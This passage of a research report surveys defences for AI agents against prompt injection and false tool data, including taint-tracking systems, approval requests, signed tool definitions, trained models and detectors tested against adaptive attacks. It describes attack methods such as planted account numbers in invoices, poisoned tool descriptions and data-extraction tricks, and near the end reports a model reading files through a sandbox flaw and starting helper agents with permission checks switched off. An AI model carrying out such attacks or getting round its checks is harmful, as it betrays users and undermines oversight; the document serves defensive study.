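Limiting an agent's permissions can't stop an attack that needs only what the task allows. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, such as tricking an agent that has permission to choose a product into choosing the attacker's. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that change only the text of the agent's answer.

Confinement can't prevent all the harm that false data causes. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that false data can make browser agents click in the wrong place and coding agents run an attacker's code, even without an injected instruction. Confinement could block a command that the task doesn't need. But in the tests by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, many of the false values only had to reach the agent's answer for the attack to succeed. If the bookkeeper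 asks the agent how much the firm owes and the supplier's server returns the wrong total, confinement has no forbidden action to block, because the agent has made only the lookup it was asked to make.

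## Taint tracking of untrusted data inside an agent

Taint tracking records where an agent's data came from, such as the account number in a payment. A narrow permission can stop the agent from paying a stranger, but it doesn't record the data's origin. To do this, the host labels each piece of data by origin when it arrives, copies the label to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks the labels before the agent acts. CaMeL and ChainCaps use versions of this idea, and other systems base their whole defence on it.

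### Labels and the join rule

The mathematics goes back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

Labels have an order, written a ⊑ b when b is at least as restrictive as a. Any two labels have a join, a ⊔ b, the least restrictive label that covers both. For integrity, the simplest labels are T (trusted) and U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U, so T ⊔ U = U. For confidentiality, they are L (public) and H (secret), with L ⊑ H.

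A finer confidentiality label lists the people who may read something, and the join keeps only the readers that both lists share. If the bookkeeper and the manager may read an email, and the bookkeeper and the supplier may read an invoice, then a summary of the two has the label

{bookkeeper, manager} ⊔ {bookkeeper, supplier} = {bookkeeper}.

The join rule is that a result y gets a label at least as restrictive as everything that influenced it:

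ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ) ⊑ ℓ(y).

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to call the tool and all the arguments are labeled T (trusted). The agent may send data out only if every recipient is on that data's list of permitted readers.

The second policy doesn't stop an injected instruction from causing a payment, but it limits what the instruction can leak. The first policy, used alone, lets a trusted request send private data to anyone, on the assumption that the user intended it. This is a form of declassification, a deliberate exception that lets secret data out. The matching exception for integrity is endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted.

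### Why one reply taints the whole context

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value through each operation. A sum, for example, depends only on the numbers added. With a language model, nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced an output, so the safe choice is to give each output the join of all the labels in the context. That label can become more restrictive as the conversation grows, but never less.

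In the bookkeeper's case, the context is trusted until the invoice arrives. After that, every call the model makes is untrusted, even if it has nothing to do with the invoice. This is over-tainting, in which labels restrict actions that the untrusted data didn't influence.

Taint tracking can greatly reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. In runs without attacks, Costa and colleagues added labels and policies to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, an older model. Its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% on its Slack tasks.

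One remedy is to find the messages that influenced an output, regenerate the output from those messages alone, and label it based on them. FIDES could use such a method, but it mainly keeps untrusted text out of the context.

### How FIDES hides a reply

FIDES extends Willison's two-model design. Its planner, the code that manages the conversation with the model, handles a tool result as follows:

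1. The tool returns its result with a label on each field.
2. The planner compares each label with the label of the context. If a field would make the context's label more restrictive, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call. Just before the call, the planner puts in the real value together with its label.
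4. If the task requires a summary or a detail from the variable, the model can put a question to the quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable with the joined labels of everything used to produce it.
5. The model can also open a variable and read it, in which case the variable's label joins the context's.
6. Ordinary code checks each proposed call against the policy and either runs it or refuses it.

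Unlike Willison's privileged model, the main model in FIDES can read untrusted text, but doing so removes its access to some tools. FIDES also hides less data from the model. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the model sees the dates and amounts, which come from the bank, but not the descriptions, which strangers may have written.

Some tasks require the agent to learn something from untrusted text before it can decide what to do. If the user wants a hotel booked only if its rating is above 4, the model has to know whether it is. FIDES lets the model ask the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. The types have an order of their own, according to how much information they can carry:

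yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A yes from an untrusted page gets a label that combines U with the yes/no type, and a policy may accept that label for a booking. This is endorsement, which is reasonable because a single yes or no can't carry an instruction. The answer can still be false, so a dishonest review site could get the agent to book a bad hotel. Costa and colleagues left enforced answer types out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so those results are little evidence of how well this kind of endorsement works.

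### The invoice with labels

The table shows the integrity labels when the bookkeeper asks the agent to fetch this month's invoice and pay it. The policy requires both the payment call and its arguments to be trusted.

| Step | Reply read into the context | Reply held in a variable |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper makes the request | Context: T | Context: T |
| The agent calls the invoice tool | Call: T, allowed | Call: T, allowed |
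| The invoice arrives with label U | Context: T ⊔ U = U | Variable: U. Context: still T |
| The agent needs an account number | From the invoice: U | From the firm's own records: T |
| The agent needs an amount | From the invoice: U | From the variable: U. After the bookkeeper confirms €1,800: T |
| The agent requests the payment | Call: U, blocked | Call and arguments: T, allowed |

FIDES has no built-in step for the bookkeeper's confirmation, since its own endorsements depend on the type of an answer. A host would have to add one. The host could also have the quarantined model choose the account from a list of those on file. A hostile invoice could then cause the money to go to the wrong supplier, but only to an account on file.

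The result depends heavily on whether the policy checks arguments. For payments, Costa and colleagues tested a policy that checked only the label of the call, not its arguments. Under it, the agent in the right-hand column could have sent money to an account number taken straight from the invoice, because the decision to pay came from the bookkeeper.

Tool descriptions are a further weakness. The formal model behind FIDES lets them carry a label, but FIDES treats them as trusted, so text in a poisoned description would count as T. A host could instead label descriptions from an unfamiliar server as U, but by the join rule the context would then be untrusted before the bookkeeper had typed anything.

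### What FIDES guarantees

The formal property that FIDES enforces is called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, written d₁ =ᴸ d₂. Let g be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls on that data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =ᴸ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂).

In other words, if the sequence of calls is fixed, changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can see. But an outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. If the agent places an order only when the firm's confidential bank balance can cover it, the supplier who receives the order learns that the firm had enough money. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because it would essentially ban an agent from writing anything public once it had read a secret.

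The paper defines explicit secrecy formally and argues that its design enforces it, but doesn't include a full proof. The property covers only secrecy. The integrity policy protects against injected commands, and it is simple enough to check directly. If a payment requires the label T and the call has the label U, the code doesn't run the call.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues paired AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with its injection tasks. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. The scoring counts some calls that the policy had blocked.

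The researchers labelled a field as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the zero shows only that the checks work when the labels are right. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which fields an attacker will choose, and a host that labelled a hostile server's replies as trusted would get no protection.

The better test of FIDES is how much work the agent can still do. These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over AgentDojo's four environments:

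| Agent | With GPT-4o | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with checks | 50% | 61% |

With GPT-4o, hiding replies in variables recovers only a small part of the performance lost to the checks. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, handled the variables better, so current models may well do better still. Some of the remaining loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

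### Shell commands and approval requests

Labels are harder to track when an agent can use a shell, the command line through which it runs other programs. One short command may start several programs, which may read files and contact websites not named in the command. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) presents a shell that observes what a command does instead of predicting it. Several of the researchers also worked on FIDES.

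Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records the files it opens, F(c), and the network addresses it contacts, E(c). The label for command c is

ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(e),

where the last two terms join the labels of every file f in F(c) and every address e in E(c). Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command has finished and then checks them. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. If a change or request breaks the policy, Flowsh asks for approval.

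One label for a whole command is coarse. A file counts as read if the command opened it, even if the command used nothing from it. A file the command wrote before opening a secret still gets the secret's label. A website also gets one label for all its pages, so a project's own code on GitHub gets the same label as a stranger's comment there.

Even so, Flowsh requires far fewer approvals than the alternatives. Kim and colleagues tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks and the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark, running each task three times. They compared it with a permissive sandbox that required approval for every call it couldn't guarantee was safe, and with a simpler system that labelled all shell output as untrusted and secret.

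| System | Office and research: approvals per completed task | Office and research: runs completed | Terminal-Bench: approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 6.7 | 96.1% | 9.7 | 77.5% |
| Simple labels | 1.8 | 60.8% | 9.4 | 67.8% |
| Flowsh | 1.2 | 88.2% | 0.4 | 67.8% |

Labels caused only some of Flowsh's failures. In 21 of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs, the task needed a program to keep running in the background, but Flowsh ends every program when its command finishes.

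In their attack tests, Kim and colleagues assumed that once hostile text reached the model, the attacker dictated everything the model wrote. With nobody available to give approval, all 51 attacks succeeded in the permissive sandbox and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh. This result is strong because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. But without approvals, Flowsh completed only 58.8% of runs on the office and research tasks, and only 6 of 27 runs on tasks that combined untrusted with confidential data. The bookkeeper's task combines the two if the agent needs the mail as well as the invoice.

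Flowsh therefore depends on the person who approves the exceptions. The tests used a simulated approver that refused every call the attack had influenced and allowed all the others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests pile up. Flowsh should help because its first request was about the attack in 39 of 45 attack runs. It can also show the user which protected file would change or where private data would go. Whether this leads people to make better decisions is untested.

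When a user lets a command change a file, the file still carries the command's label, so it is untrusted if the command had read untrusted data. A careless approval does less damage in this respect, because it permits only that change and doesn't mark the file's contents as trusted.

### Influence that leaves no copied text

An untrusted reply can change what an agent does even if none of its words appear in the agent's next call. For example, a remark on an invoice might lead the agent to make a second payment, using an account number and amount from the firm's records. A tracker that searched the payment for text from the invoice would find none.

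*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that audits the log of a finished session. For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint first looks for source text that the agent copied, reworded or used in fragments. If it finds none, it replaces the suspicious reply with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the reply influenced the call.

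The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own. In half of them, untrusted data influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of these cases, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. FIDES found 54%, and 50.5% of its reports were correct. NeuroTaint also found 37 of the 40 cases where the influence left no copied text.

The comparison is probably unfair to FIDES. Cai and colleagues treat it as a detector that looks for known paths from one tool to another. But Costa and colleagues describe a design in which every call takes the label of the context that produced it, even if no words were copied. A second payment prompted by an invoice the model had read would therefore be labeled untrusted. FIDES is also meant to block anything that untrusted data *might* have influenced, whereas NeuroTaint is meant to establish what it did influence. The two systems scored almost the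 same on two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead.

NeuroTaint works on logs, so it can't prevent a payment, but it could help the firm find out afterwards which reply had caused one. To detect influence where no text was copied, it relies on a model's guess about what an agent would have done instead of rerunning the agent.

An agent can also leak secrets without copying text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies attempts to extract private data from someone else's agent. In one attack, the attacker shares a list of true and false facts about a person and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the remaining entries show the attacker which facts are true. In a second attack, the attacker presents the request as joint work on a shared document. In a third, the request arrives through one channel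 and the agent discloses the data through another.

The FlowSeal defence labels private records by owner. Code outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the outgoing content with the protected records and returns either "safe" or "blocked". The table gives the share of private items leaked when the only defence is instructions to the model, and the share leaked under FlowSeal.

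| Attack | Instructions only | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work on a document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting the false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Agents with FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for agents given the instructions. Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a protected record can reach an outsider unless the checking model makes a mistake. The results therefore depend heavily on that model. When they replaced it with a checker that always answered "blocked", agents completed none of the harmless tasks, partly because the simulated owners ignored requests for consent. When the checker always answered "safe", 24.9% of private items leaked in the joint-work attack. The labels determine when a check happens, but a language model makes most of the difficult decisions about declassification.

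FlowSeal also often withholds records that it should share. When owners were willing to consent, it shared the requested records in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences. Shim and colleagues exclude hostile tools and prompt injection, so their results don't show how well FlowSeal would work if a hostile server's text reached the checking model.

### Labels lost in summaries and memory

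Long conversations eventually fill a model's context. The host then has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. The summary may combine the user's words with text from documents and tool results, usually without marking the source of each part.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the host inserted the summary as a message from the user. Anything that trusts user messages would therefore also trust any content from a hostile server's reply that ended up in the summary.

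They measured the consequences with Progent, which writes an agent's permissions from the user's request. They had it write new rules for each request because this let the agent complete 68% of later tasks, compared with only 12% when the rules were fixed at the start. In one test, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which an attacker wrote, gives a different account number as plain information. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Rules based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. Rules based on the user's own messages never allowed it. In another run, an agent working from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 cases.

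Better summaries would solve only part of the problem. Two recent models wrote 220 summaries that kept an account number from an injected instruction, and 219 of those summaries marked the number as suspicious. The same models mostly left the number unmarked when it appeared as ordinary data.

Fei and colleagues propose keeping the user's words separate from the summary. The host attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and carries the message through compaction unchanged. Before Progent writes new rules, a check confirms that every message is present, unaltered and in order. If the check fails, the agent can't make any calls. The agent still reads the summary, but Progent bases its rules only on the user's messages. In 40 sessions with attacks, the number of attacks that succeeded because of compaction fell from seven to none. OpenAI made a simpler change in October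 2026, when the part of Codex that reviews an agent's actions began treating summaries as the assistant's words rather than the user's.

This study concerns permissions, but a system that tracks taint labels faces the same step. Under the join rule, a summary should get the most restrictive label among its inputs. A summary that includes untrusted data could then never be treated as the user's own words, but a single invoice read early on would make the rest of the session untrusted. Hiding replies in variables, as FIDES does, should reduce this problem, because a summary of a context that never contained the invoice could stay trusted. The nearest evidence is a test of CaMeL, which also attaches labels to values. After compaction, 3 of 36 attacks on it succeeded.

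An agent's long-term memory can lose labels in a similar way. In one scenario from Cai and colleagues, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report days later, after the session that held the information about its origin has ended. The remedy is to store the label with the data. NeuroTaint does this for notes in an agent's memory, and Flowsh does it for files, so a file that the agent downloads today is still labeled untrusted in next week's session.

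### False data with a correct label

A label records where data came from, and says nothing about whether it is true. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that has only the text to go by. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the two kinds of record differ statistically. If an attacker copies the supplier's usual format and chooses plausible values, the distance is zero, and the system accepts forged invoices exactly as often as real ones.

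Knowing who wrote a record gets around this limit when the attacker is a stranger, such as the delivery company's employee who fills in the remarks field. It doesn't help when the supplier's own server is hostile, because a false invoice from that server has the same origin, and so the same label, as an accurate one. Endorsement doesn't help much either. If the server adds €150 to the bill and the bookkeeper confirms the amount without looking it up, the false amount becomes trusted and the payment passes every check.

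Labels can also help when the bookkeeper only asks how much the firm owes. FIDES doesn't block a false total in an answer to the user, but the total keeps its untrusted label, which the host could display. The bookkeeper would then see that the figure comes only from the supplier, and could check it against the purchase order before relying on it.

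## How the defences perform when tested

The bookkeeper's host can limit payments and track where data came from. It can also check whether the supplier's server has changed, ask the bookkeeper to approve each action, use a model trained to resist injected instructions, or add a separate detector. Test results for these defences depend heavily on the attacker. One detector stopped every attack in a fixed test, but let through more than a quarter when the attacker could learn from failed attempts.

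### Signed and fingerprinted tool definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that whoever provides a tool should sign its definition. The provider uses a private key to compute a signature σ for the definition D, and the client checks it with the matching public key pk:

Verify(pk, D, σ) = valid.

Each signed definition has a version number and states the permissions the tool needs. A changed definition needs a new version and a new approval from the user. The signature would stop a stranger from offering a tool under the supplier's name, if the client got the supplier's key from a source it can trust. It would also stop an intruder who controls the server but lacks the signing key from rewriting the definition. But a supplier who is hostile from the start can validly sign a poisoned description.

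A client can also detect changes without the provider's help. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a fingerprint of its definition, a short value computed by a hash function H. Before it shows the model a later definition Dₜ, it checks that

H(Dₜ) = H(D₀),

where D₀ is the definition the user approved. Invariant Labs recommended this kind of check in its April 2025 notification about tool poisoning. It would have caught Deadbugz, which changed its descriptions after three calls, but only if the client had repeated the check during the session. The fingerprint also has to cover everything the model reads, including parameter definitions and prompt templates.

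Fingerprints don't distinguish a corrected typo from an attack, so every edit triggers another approval request. A client could make these requests easier to review by showing only the words that changed.

Neither method covers a tool's output or code. The postmark-mcp package added its hidden recipient in code, a change that could have left every tool definition the same. For a local server, the host can fingerprint the whole package and refuse automatic updates. A client can't do this for a remote server because it never receives the server's code.

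### Whether people review what they approve

Re-approval protects users only if they read the request. The 93% approval rate that Anthropic found for Claude Code's requests doesn't show on its own that people approve carelessly. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, then

P(approve) = (1 − h) · P(approve | harmless) + h · P(approve | harmful).

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A user who refuses every harmful request and a user who refuses none could then have overall approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. The overall rate is therefore almost no help in estimating P(approve | harmful), which is the probability that matters.

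There is reason to doubt that people review requests closely. Anthropic found that people pay less attention as they receive more requests, and participants interviewed by Song and colleagues described the same habit. But the interviews don't measure how often people refuse a harmful action in their own work.

Even an attentive user can judge only what the approval dialog shows. Cursor's dialog once hid the argument that contained a stolen key, and postmark-mcp added its extra recipient after any approval. A payment to the wrong account is easier to catch, especially if the host displays a warning that the firm has never paid that account before.

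Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that asking a person for approval also gives an attacker someone to deceive. They think the deepest open problem for defences outside the model is handling tasks in which untrusted content has to lead to an action, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar.

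### The NSA's guidance

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* guidance (May 2026) warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities or access to more data without new approval. Users may never learn of the change.

The guidance recommends several controls, which differ in how much they would do against a hostile server:

- **Signed messages with expiry times.** These reveal tampering on the way and stop an attacker from replaying old messages. A hostile server can still sign a false reply.
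- **Sandboxes for tools.** The operating system denies each tool any files and networks it doesn't need. This would have limited what the malware in the MIOU case could steal.
- **A filter on outgoing connections.** The agent's environment can contact only listed addresses, which blocks leaks to unknown machines but not leaks through an approved service.
- **Checks on every output.** The NSA advises treating a tool's output as untrusted even when the organisation has vetted the tool, and suggests length limits, keyword scans and detection of injected prompts.
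- **Detailed logs.** These record each call's exact parameters and, where feasible, a hash of the result. If the firm also kept the invoice itself, the hash could show that nobody had altered the copy since the agent received it.

The NSA also prefers local servers for private data. A local server keeps the data off a stranger's machine but runs its code on the user's own computer, so the advice is safe only with the sandboxing and code audits that the NSA also recommends. The agency advises caution with security proxies that inspect MCP traffic because the products are still immature.

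The guidance is based on published attacks and established security practice, but it includes no measurements of how well its controls work. Its advice on sandboxes and restricting outgoing connections has the firmest basis, because these controls don't depend on recognising hostile text.

### Models trained to resist injection

Developers also train models to ignore instructions that arrive in tool results, and report how well this works in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against that model and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario.

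It matters a great deal whether such a rate counts attempts or scenarios. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.41% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 56%. If the 0.41% is already the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, the risk to a user is far lower.

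Real attempts aren't independent, as figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 show. In adaptive tests by the security company Gray Swan, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The gap probably means that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure rate as climbing toward certainty, a stronger claim than these figures support. Still, a defence that fails in most scenarios after a hundred attempts offers little protection against an attacker who can easily try again.

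Newer models have done better, though not necessarily on every test. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. On coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has since upgraded both models twice, most recently on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for the first upgrade, reports better resistance to injection but a relative weakness for accepting claims of authorisation that the model can't verify. The weakness was found in a broader test of behaviour, but it could help an attacker whose message claims that the user has already agreed.

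Each company chooses the attacks in its own system card, so an independent test is a better basis for comparing companies. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of attack on several models without any added defence. The more successful of two attacks worked in 1.8% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 50.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are small or older models, so the results don't show how the companies' best current models compare. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

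Training a model to resist attacks can have side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a training method meant to resist adaptive attacks, examines 46 mathematics problems that the original model solved but on which the trained model was marked wrong. Only four of these failures were reasoning errors. In 20, the final answer switched to an unrelated problem, and in 12, the scoring program marked a correct answer wrong.

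### Why fixed tests overstate protection

In a fixed test, the attacks exist before the defence does. AgentDojo, the benchmark most often used for agents, comes with a set of hand-written injections. Let S(a, D) be the success rate of attack a against defence D, and let A be all the attacks an attacker could try. A fixed test measures one attack a₀, and

S(a₀, D) ≤ max S(a, D), taken over every a in A.

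A defence can reduce the success rate of a benchmark's attacks to zero by recognising the benchmark's wording, while the success rate of the strongest possible attack stays high. Searching for better attacks gives a more realistic figure, but the true maximum may be higher, since no search tries every attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, including special prompts, trained models and detectors. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers reached 100%.

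Those attackers had unusual advantages. They had full knowledge of the defences and ample computing power, and some received feedback from human experts, according to Ma and colleagues. The study therefore shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary one would. It also didn't test confinement or taint tracking.

Image-recognition research went through the same cycle earlier. Ma and colleagues recall a 2020 study that broke thirteen defences even though their inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Tests by a defence's inventors are therefore weaker evidence than tests by outsiders who have a reason to break it.

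Adaptive tests are becoming easier to repeat. *AutoPI* (2026) automates the search for attacks and applies it to Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 AgentDojo scenarios, one for each user task. Its other benchmark also scores whether the agent hides the injection and the harmful action from the user. This is useful because a user who learns of a harmful payment immediately may still be able to stop it.

### Detectors against an adaptive attacker

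A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks tool results for injections before the agent reads them. Ma and colleagues compared four detectors with other defences. Their attacker was a language model with no access to the internals of the agent or its defence, or to the request the user would make. The only feedback it received was how often each injection worked, and it had six rounds to improve the injection.

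The table shows their results on three of AgentDojo's four environments, with the older model GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warning in the prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
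| Spotlighting | Markers around outside text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Detector | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits on tool calls | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Planned tool calls, with a model as checker | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
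| CaMeL | Fixed plan and data tracking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Tracking of each argument's origin | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard scores perfectly in the fixed test but fails against 28% of adaptive attacks. It also removes harmless text the agent needs, which is probably why the agent completes far fewer tasks. DataFilter interferes much less with ordinary work, but a third of adaptive attacks get through.

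Against weak defences, the fixed attack sometimes did better than the adaptive one, because the adaptive attacker had to produce a new injection and couldn't fall back on the original. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide. The adaptive search was also limited to six rounds, and with twelve, success against PIGuard rose to 30.8%.

A detector adds little protection to a model that already resists attacks well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the PIGuard detector reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 1.8% to 0.8%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 70.2% to 47.4%. With the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

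Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more for the agent to work out. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified everything, and 31.1% when the agent had to find details such as a payee in outside content, as in the bookkeeper's request to pay an invoice. The rate was 54.2% when the user left the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. This last figure comes from only 24 cases, based on four tasks, but the difference also appeared without any defence.

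### Confinement and taint tracking under attack

Defences that limit the agent's actions did better in the same tests. Across five models, no more than 1.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time against Progent, which checks each call against rules. Like CaMeL, DRIFT plans the agent's calls, but it uses a model to judge departures from the plan. Adaptive attacks at least doubled its failure rate on most of the models.

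Some results were worse than the low averages. When the user left the action open, adaptive attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded against Progent in five of 24 cases. CaMeL also did much worse on one model when Li and colleagues tested it with different attacks, so 1.8% isn't a general upper limit.

Few attacks succeed against ROPE, and it interferes little with ordinary work. It blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content instead of the user, so it would block a payment to an account number taken from the invoice. Several of the researchers who built AutoDojo also built ROPE, so an outside test would be useful. But some of them also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT, and they reported those systems' failures plainly.

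Narisetty and colleagues separately tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and repeated the experiment three times. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed with knowledge of Progent did no better, at 2.6%.

This is weak evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attacks. The researchers never tried their new attack on an undefended agent, so, as they acknowledge, it may have been less persuasive than the standard one. They also wrote only one design, by hand, and didn't use an automatic search to improve it. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, though they say clearly that the result doesn't settle the question.

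Li and colleagues got a similar result when they tested their own defence, PACE, which checks a call's effects just before it runs. They ran a small adaptive search for ways to make the agent exceed its user's authority, and it failed on all 30 targets. With no successes in 30 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The test also left out harm that stays within the user's authority. Fei and colleagues tried eight adaptive attacks on their own method for carrying the user's words through compaction, and none succeeded.

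Most of these tests put hostile text in tool results but keep the tool descriptions honest. This matches an honest server passing on a stranger's text, but a hostile server also controls the descriptions. Progent did much worse on MCPTox, where the descriptions are poisoned. AutoDojo counts only harmful actions, so an agent that gives its user a false total would pass.

Tests of confinement usually assume that the agent won't attack the limits itself. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, an incident Anthropic rates as low in severity. According to commentary on the system card, the model also sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with those checks switched off. These cases show why a permission check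 should run where the agent can't disable it, although none of them involved a hostile server.

### Completed tasks, cost and interruptions

Strong protection often reduces what an agent can do. CaMeL's inventors reported that an agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues found a much larger drop in tests without attacks, from 89.5% to 38.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and from 70.2% to 40.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The inventors used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that may have been better at writing the programs CaMeL needs.

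Progent reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the model. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence but only 6.7% with Progent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. With ROPE, the two models completed 43.3% and 25.0%. A low attack success rate means little if the agent also fails at nearly everything its user wants, so attack success and task completion have to be considered together.

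Li and colleagues report that PACE lowered performance on the full benchmarks by at most three percentage points. In a 1,167-case comparison with different parts of PACE switched off, most of the added security came from checking a call's effects against the user's authority.

These defences also take more computing. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. In the tests by Narisetty and colleagues, an agent with Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the rules and then reviewed them after each tool call. The added expense would be barely noticeable for an agent that pays a few invoices a month, but it could matter for one that handles thousands of requests.

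Interruptions are harder to compare, because many tests either approve every request automatically or refuse them all. The Flowsh tests are an exception, because they measured approval requests per completed task. If users must read each request carefully, that rate may matter more to them than token use.

### The defences side by side

The table includes two defences from earlier in the report: the scanner for tool descriptions and the use of independent records to check a reply.

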